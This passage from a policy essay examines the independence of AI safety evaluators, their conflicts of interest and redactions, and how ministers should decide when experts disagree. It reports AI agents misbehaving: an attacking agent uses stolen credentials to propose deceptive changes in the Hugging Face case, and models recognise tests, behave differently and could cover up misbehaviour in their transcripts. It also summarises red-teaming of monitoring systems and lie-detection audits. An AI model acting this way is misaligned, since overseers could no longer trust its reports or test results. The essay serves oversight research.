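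The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators publish with their reports. It bars the examined company from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR used it for a report on four AI companies in May, and Transluce will use it for the OpenAI pilot.

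### Job talks, former employers and shared donors

Joe Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 is that its checklist question about employment covers only the present. The question is whether anyone on the evaluation works "simultaneously" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, asks about the previous four years.

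Bak-Coleman gives three examples of people who passed through this gap. The evaluators or the people themselves disclosed the evidence for each, but readers would have had to look in different places to find it.

The most recent case concerns METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own account of its process. METR's disclosure does not remove the evaluator's incentive to favour Anthropic, and readers cannot tell which judgements that person influenced.

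Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and then helped with its report on the four companies, which included OpenAI. The researcher mentions the move on their own website, but according to Bak-Coleman it is missing from the report's checklist. This gap is more serious, because someone reading only the report would not know about the move. A co-author of Transluce's report on how models respond to mental health problems had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its documentation for GPT-4o, one of the models evaluated.

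OpenAI's rules for its pilots include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, so the company and the evaluators seem to recognise the problem. A former employee could be too forgiving or too harsh, but may notice things that nobody else would. Asking evaluators where they have worked in the last few years would take very little effort and let readers weigh this.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a company from controlling a rival's evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. American heart doctors' associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join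 the discussion but not vote.

Goodfire may also have reasons to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An interest in OpenAI would not cancel out an interest in its rival, because the two could affect different judgements, and a lay reader would find it hard to guess which ones.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broadest criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member who used to be its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated advanced AI as a threat to humanity.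 Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures".

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which led to the second article, on AEF-1's gaps. Bak-Coleman expects others to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. Those facts would weaken the suspicion of greed but do little to rule out a shared outlook.

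METR's policy includes a useful test of whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading about all the staff's potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman thinks evaluators' ties to the industry through donors and jobs fail this test. But those ties don't show whether the evaluators' reports are slanted, or in which direction. A donor who owns AI shares might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears human extinction might prefer alarming ones.

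Even if no report is slanted, shared donors and staff reduce the value of a second opinion, as one would expect from Krishna and Morgan's model. If Apollo, METR and Transluce all agreed about an OpenAI model, a minister would still want to hear from someone whose funding and career are outside this group. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Forum member that Bak-Coleman describes as an exception to the pattern, might help the minister find such a person.

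### Findings that developers would not have chosen

Evaluators' published reports are better evidence about capture than their personal connections. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

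Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote an updated review in addition to its original one. METR published both and advised readers to use the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it. A captured evaluator would more likely have published only the updated review, which was milder.

METR has also tested the companies' defences by attacking them. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and reported several new weaknesses in March. In October METR reported similar results from testing at OpenAI, which its employee did with someone from Redwood Research.

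On 5 November, METR published its largest study of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does some of the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying the company's internal data. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes.

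Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but were very uncertain about that too.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions could give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, which would mean that in the past year Anthropic made between about 13 months and nearly three years of progress at its old speed. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, possibly because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because its models are less tuned to such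 tests than others.

Little of this uncertainty reached the public. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the figure "around twice as quickly" without a range. An independent evaluator cannot do much about this, but a legislator's own staff could.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

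Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by 15 July. Embedded access gave lay people this criticism, which no outsider could have made from the public report alone.

But readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, as METR had begun the work before Anthropic announced narrower categories for redaction in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say which conclusions depended on missing evidence, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

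Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The commercial reason for the redactions may be genuine, but they mean that a senator who distrusted Anthropic's account of its own speed must now trust METR's, as the pessimists predicted. Having a second team examine the same data would help, and readers would not need to see it.

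How much companies redact seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave. METR stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The November assessment was about how Anthropic improves its models, which is very valuable information to competitors.

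### How much the criticism proves

METR did not lose access after its criticism. Three months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR access for the study of acceleration, and in October it gave a team employee-like access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after the Hugging Face report. This is some evidence against the fear that companies will shut out anyone who embarrasses them, although doing so in the autumn of 2026 would have looked terrible.

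However, both of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research agreed with the company's main conclusion. In May METR accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. In November it agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. An honest evaluator would write this if the models were safe, but so would an evaluator that felt free to criticise a survey but did not feel free to call a model dangerous.

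Some made-up probabilities show how far the two reviews should move a doubtful reader. Suppose that a captured evaluator would publish criticism like this half as often as an independent one. Suppose too that a captured evaluator would always endorse the company's main conclusion, and that an independent one would do so 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the reviews count as separate pieces of evidence, they multiply the odds that METR is independent by

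(2 × 0.95)² ≈ 3.6

A reader who started out 50% confident that the evaluators are independent should now be about 78% confident. Nearly all of the increase comes from the criticism. The endorsements are almost worthless as evidence, because independent and captured evaluators would both usually give them. A much better test will come when METR or another embedded evaluator believes that a company should stop using a valuable model.

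### Evaluators who work for governments

Government evaluators do not depend on developers for pay or repeat work. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Their staff can also see classified information about threats, which nonprofit staff usually cannot see.

Government institutes can still be captured, but often by ministers rather than AI companies. Ministers may want good news about an industry they are counting on for growth, or bad news about a company they dislike. In 2025 Britain and the United States both changed their institutes' names and priorities. Britain replaced "safety" with "security", and the United States dropped "safety". In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the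 American centre was about to get another director.

The British institute began without legal power to demand access to models and has worked by agreement with developers, so it shares some of METR's dependence on their goodwill. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows the European Commission to require access to a general-purpose model and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

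The United States has not published the terms of its framework for testing advanced models. Transluce's readers know that OpenAI can request redactions and that some results will never be published, but nobody outside the US framework can tell whether its testers may publish an unfavourable result, what a developer may withhold from them, or which official can overrule them. The testers may be entirely independent of the companies, but members of Congress can't verify that without seeing the terms.

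Government evaluators are also less separate from the nonprofits than they look. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties spread scarce expertise, but they also make the institute less useful as a second opinion on METR's work.

### Who can dismiss an interpreter

| Interpreter | Who admits or appoints it | Who can overrule or replace it |
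|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require some redactions and need not invite METR back, but cannot veto a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | OpenAI decides on access; its executives or a board committee hear complaints |
| An auditor under the White House Accord | The company that hires it | The company can choose another auditor |
| A developer's own safety staff | The developer | The developer can fire them |
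| A government institute | Ministers, or the Commerce Secretary | The same officials can change its leaders and its priorities |

In most of these cases, the party being examined has the power to replace the interpreter. Ministers have that power over their own institutes, which gives them more control but also makes it easier to get the report they want.

A legislature is much less able to check an evaluator's work than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is. If a Senate committee doubted METR's reading of Anthropic's data, it could hold another hearing or issue a subpoena, but it could not give a second team the access METR had. The OpenAI committee could more easily ask for a second team. It will also see all of Transluce's findings, including those about internal models, so its members will know more than any legislator when they decide whether to act.

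## Does the courtroom evidence apply to AI?

Jurors decide a case on evidence that both sides have seen and argued over. Legislators who read a report on an AI model usually know less about the model than the company that built it or the evaluator who wrote the report. If a trial's rules protect jurors from their lack of expertise, legislators without such rules could do worse than jurors, even if they are just as good at judging experts.

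### Who can get the evidence

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial and question its witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses. If a party deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell jurors to presume the records would have hurt that party. Criminal defendants have weaker rights, and the public defenders Jin and Salehi interviewed often could not get software companies to cooperate.

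AI developers can usually decide what outsiders see. California requires them to report "critical safety incidents", but the law defines these too narrowly to cover the Hugging Face attack (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). METR's investigators could ask OpenAI for more data, and several times got it, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers also strongly influence when outsiders assess them, what the assessment covers and what becomes public.

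A legal power to demand records would help only if the records exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often treat documenting their data as slow, optional work, and that no rule clearly states what they must keep. A legislature therefore has to tell developers what to record long before anyone needs to see the records.

### How much access an audit needs

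Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, which stood in for computing power, as well as how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make. They measured the auditors' success on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries and computing power helped much more than looking inside the model. The answer depends on averages of outputs that any customer can see.

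The second was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues scored this by the chance that the auditor finds a substituted answer more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Auditors with full access to the model's internal calculations averaged about 0.69.

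The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and some auditors could see the results from one or more layers.

| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer | 0.98 |
| 3,000 transcripts, all six layers on offer | 0.99 |
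| The same, but with new kinds of lie | 0.67 |

Access to one layer helped the auditor slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and the other five layers added almost nothing. A developer that wants to protect its secrets could therefore share only one layer without hindering the auditor much, at least on this task.

A legislature would do better to match an auditor's access to the question it wants answered than to require the same access for every audit. To check a hiring tool for bias, a regulator might need only a very large number of free queries. If the regulator suspects the developer of doctoring answers, more queries will not help. The exact figures may not apply to a real audit, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs. The researchers also always knew the right answers and could train their auditors on them, which may not be possible in a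 real audit.

### Opponents who look for errors

A lawyer's client gains when the other side's expert is wrong. AI evaluators seldom face anyone with that motive, and some share methods and donors. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

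That reason is plausible. But a second institute funded by the same donors would have less incentive to attack AVERI's methods than a defence lawyer has to attack a prosecution expert's.

### Systems that change and mistakes that stay hidden

The facts of a crime do not change while the jury deliberates, but a developer can update a model the day after an evaluator finishes testing it. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance of a change that makes a report misleading. The chance that the report still holds after a year is

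0.9¹² ≈ 28%

A yearly audit, like the one Illinois requires, would then usually be out of date before the next one arrived.

Courts seldom find out which expert was right. DNA evidence sometimes clears a prisoner years later, but most verdicts never get such a test. Mistakes about AI models can stay hidden for years too.

Regulators do have more chances to learn than juries. A jury disbands after one case, while a regulator hears from the same evaluators repeatedly. A regulator can also watch how a model behaves in limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a new model saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before letting some people use the model again. Outsiders know this because OpenAI chose to publish it, so a regulator that wanted such feedback regularly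 would have to require it.

### What the interpreters cannot read

A DNA analyst can usually explain to another analyst how a result came about, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model did what it did. Evaluators struggle even with the written record. The AI agents that helped METR study the Hugging Face attack produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious changes to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent's proposal was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness. METR's staff caught this mistake, but they could not check every summary so closely.

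The records may also be false. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that evaluators should not trust transcripts from a system that might be working against them, although current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do.

Tools that look inside a model have limits too, as the drop from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie shows. If the auditor's suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor set to catch 80% of lies would wrongly flag less than 1% of honest replies at 0.99 and about 59% at 0.67. Its control score would fall from about 79 points to 21. An evaluator who tested the tool only on familiar lies could honestly tell a minister that it worked almost perfectly.

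Models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its May 2026 report. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that safe models always pass a test, and that dangerous ones fail it 95% of the time. A model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, that chance rises to about 5.5%.

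Awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, truthfully or not, changed the results a lot. The finding is reassuring for a developer, and an outsider would need the developer's records of real use to check it.

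UK AISI concluded in May that most current methods of oversight still work well. By 2 December, its researchers had found that many of the properties these methods rely on are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

The 25 experts interviewed for the May report disagreed about how much one can learn from *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In experiments on jurors and debates, one side usually had the better evidence or the right answer, and researchers tested whether lay people could recognise it. In a dispute about honeypots, there may be no expert who knows which side is right.

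### Deciding without knowing who is right

In court, the *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence leaves jurors unsure. A criminal jury that cannot choose between two DNA experts has to acquit if nothing else proves guilt, and it can do so without understanding DNA.

How sure a jury should be to convict depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

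A minister can set a standard for AI in the same way. Suppose that releasing a model gains 1 if it is safe and loses 99 if it is not, while refusing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of harm, the expected result of release is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p

This is positive only if p is below 1%.

Now suppose that one credible evaluator puts the probability of harm at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The minister cannot tell who is right, but gives the more worried evaluator a probability w of being right. The overall probability of harm is

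0.001 × (1 − w) + 0.10 × w

which passes 1% once w is more than about 9%. Unless the minister is at least 91% confident in the reassuring evaluator, the dispute is enough to justify refusing. The minister has to judge only whether the worried evaluator is credible, which is easier than judging who is right.

The minister also decides how much a safe release is worth and how bad a harmful one would be. Otherwise, Guerrero's interested experts would make these value judgements without anyone noticing. The judgements can greatly change the limit. If the model could save many lives, so that a safe release gains 9 instead of 1, the limit rises from 1% to 9/108, or about 8%.

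A developer that has the burden of proof also has a reason to open its records. The minister can presume that anything the developer withholds is unfavourable, as a judge may presume about destroyed records. A passed test would not meet the burden if it left a 5.5% chance of danger, so the developer would have to offer more, such as access to the model's layers. Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have similarly had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

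This protects the minister from evaluators who want models released, but evaluators who want every model stopped only have to keep a dispute going, and a minister who always refuses has no meaningful control.

### The dissenter's veto

If a single credible objection blocks a release, every credible evaluator has a veto. A rival developer could pay an evaluator to object, and an evaluator who fears all advanced AI might sincerely object to every release.

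How much harm this does depends on how many people can object. Suppose that evaluators work independently, and that each objects to 50% of unacceptable models and 5% of acceptable ones. The minister's control score would be:

| Rule | 4 evaluators | 20 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the release | 75 | 36 |
| Three objections block the release | 31 | 92 |

With 20 evaluators, the one-objection rule would block 64% of acceptable models. With four, as in OpenAI's pilots, it would block only 19% of them and still stop 94% of the unacceptable ones. Giving each evaluator a veto may therefore be reasonable while few have access, but the minister should require more objections as more evaluators gain access. These scores also depend on the evaluators being independent. If they always agreed, the score would be 45 under either rule, no matter how many there were.

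The minister could also ask dissenters to name a test result that would change their minds, order that test, and set the objection aside if the model passes. This would discourage people who object to everything. But it would be unfair to an expert who argues that no existing test can settle the matter, a serious position in the dispute over honeypots.

Another answer is to make the decision smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them and renewing permission repeatedly, with tests before release playing a smaller part. Suppose that a limited release gains 0.2 if the model is safe and loses 2 if it is not. The limit is then

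0.2 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 9%

A minister who gave the two evaluators equal weight would put the probability of harm at about 5%, so would refuse a full release but allow a limited one. That compromise works only if limiting the release also limits the harm. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, when OpenAI had not released the main model involved to anyone.

Someone must still decide who counts as credible, and developers will want their harshest critics excluded. The minister should make that decision before any particular model is in dispute.

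### Which findings carry over

| Finding | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Jurors and untrained judges miss many flaws in research | Carries over, and matters more because there is less other evidence |
| Deliberation helps jurors compare experts | Carries over to boards and committees whose members see the same evidence |
| An opposing expert makes jurors doubt good and bad testimony alike | Carries over, but its effect on safety can reverse if the developer has the burden of proof |
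| Judges do better when both debaters can quote the same text | Weakens if only one side has the records |
| Weak methods survive when nobody challenges them | Carries over, probably more strongly |
| The risk of exclusion deters weak experts | Weakens while evaluators are scarce and developers choose them |
| Experts lean towards those who hire them | Carries over to auditors whom companies pay |
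| Random back-checks make auditors more truthful | Carries over to things one can measure again, and weakens for hidden dangers |

The possible reversal comes from the difference in stakes. Suppose again that an opposing expert makes people reject 60% of reports instead of 40%, whether or not the reports are sound. If releasing an unacceptable model loses 99 and releasing an acceptable one gains 1, the extra rejections are worthwhile on average whenever more than 1% of models are unacceptable. But the regulator still has no control. If the experts cannot help it tell the models apart, it would do better to block every model without hearing from them.

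Experts' loyalty to whoever hired them may do more damage in AI oversight than in court. When each side's expert favours that side, jurors who hear both can at least see that they disagree, and the truth may lie somewhere in between. But an AI company's own safety staff and the auditor it pays both have reasons to favour the company. A minister who hears only from them will see two reports that agree, and may take the agreement as a sign that both are right.
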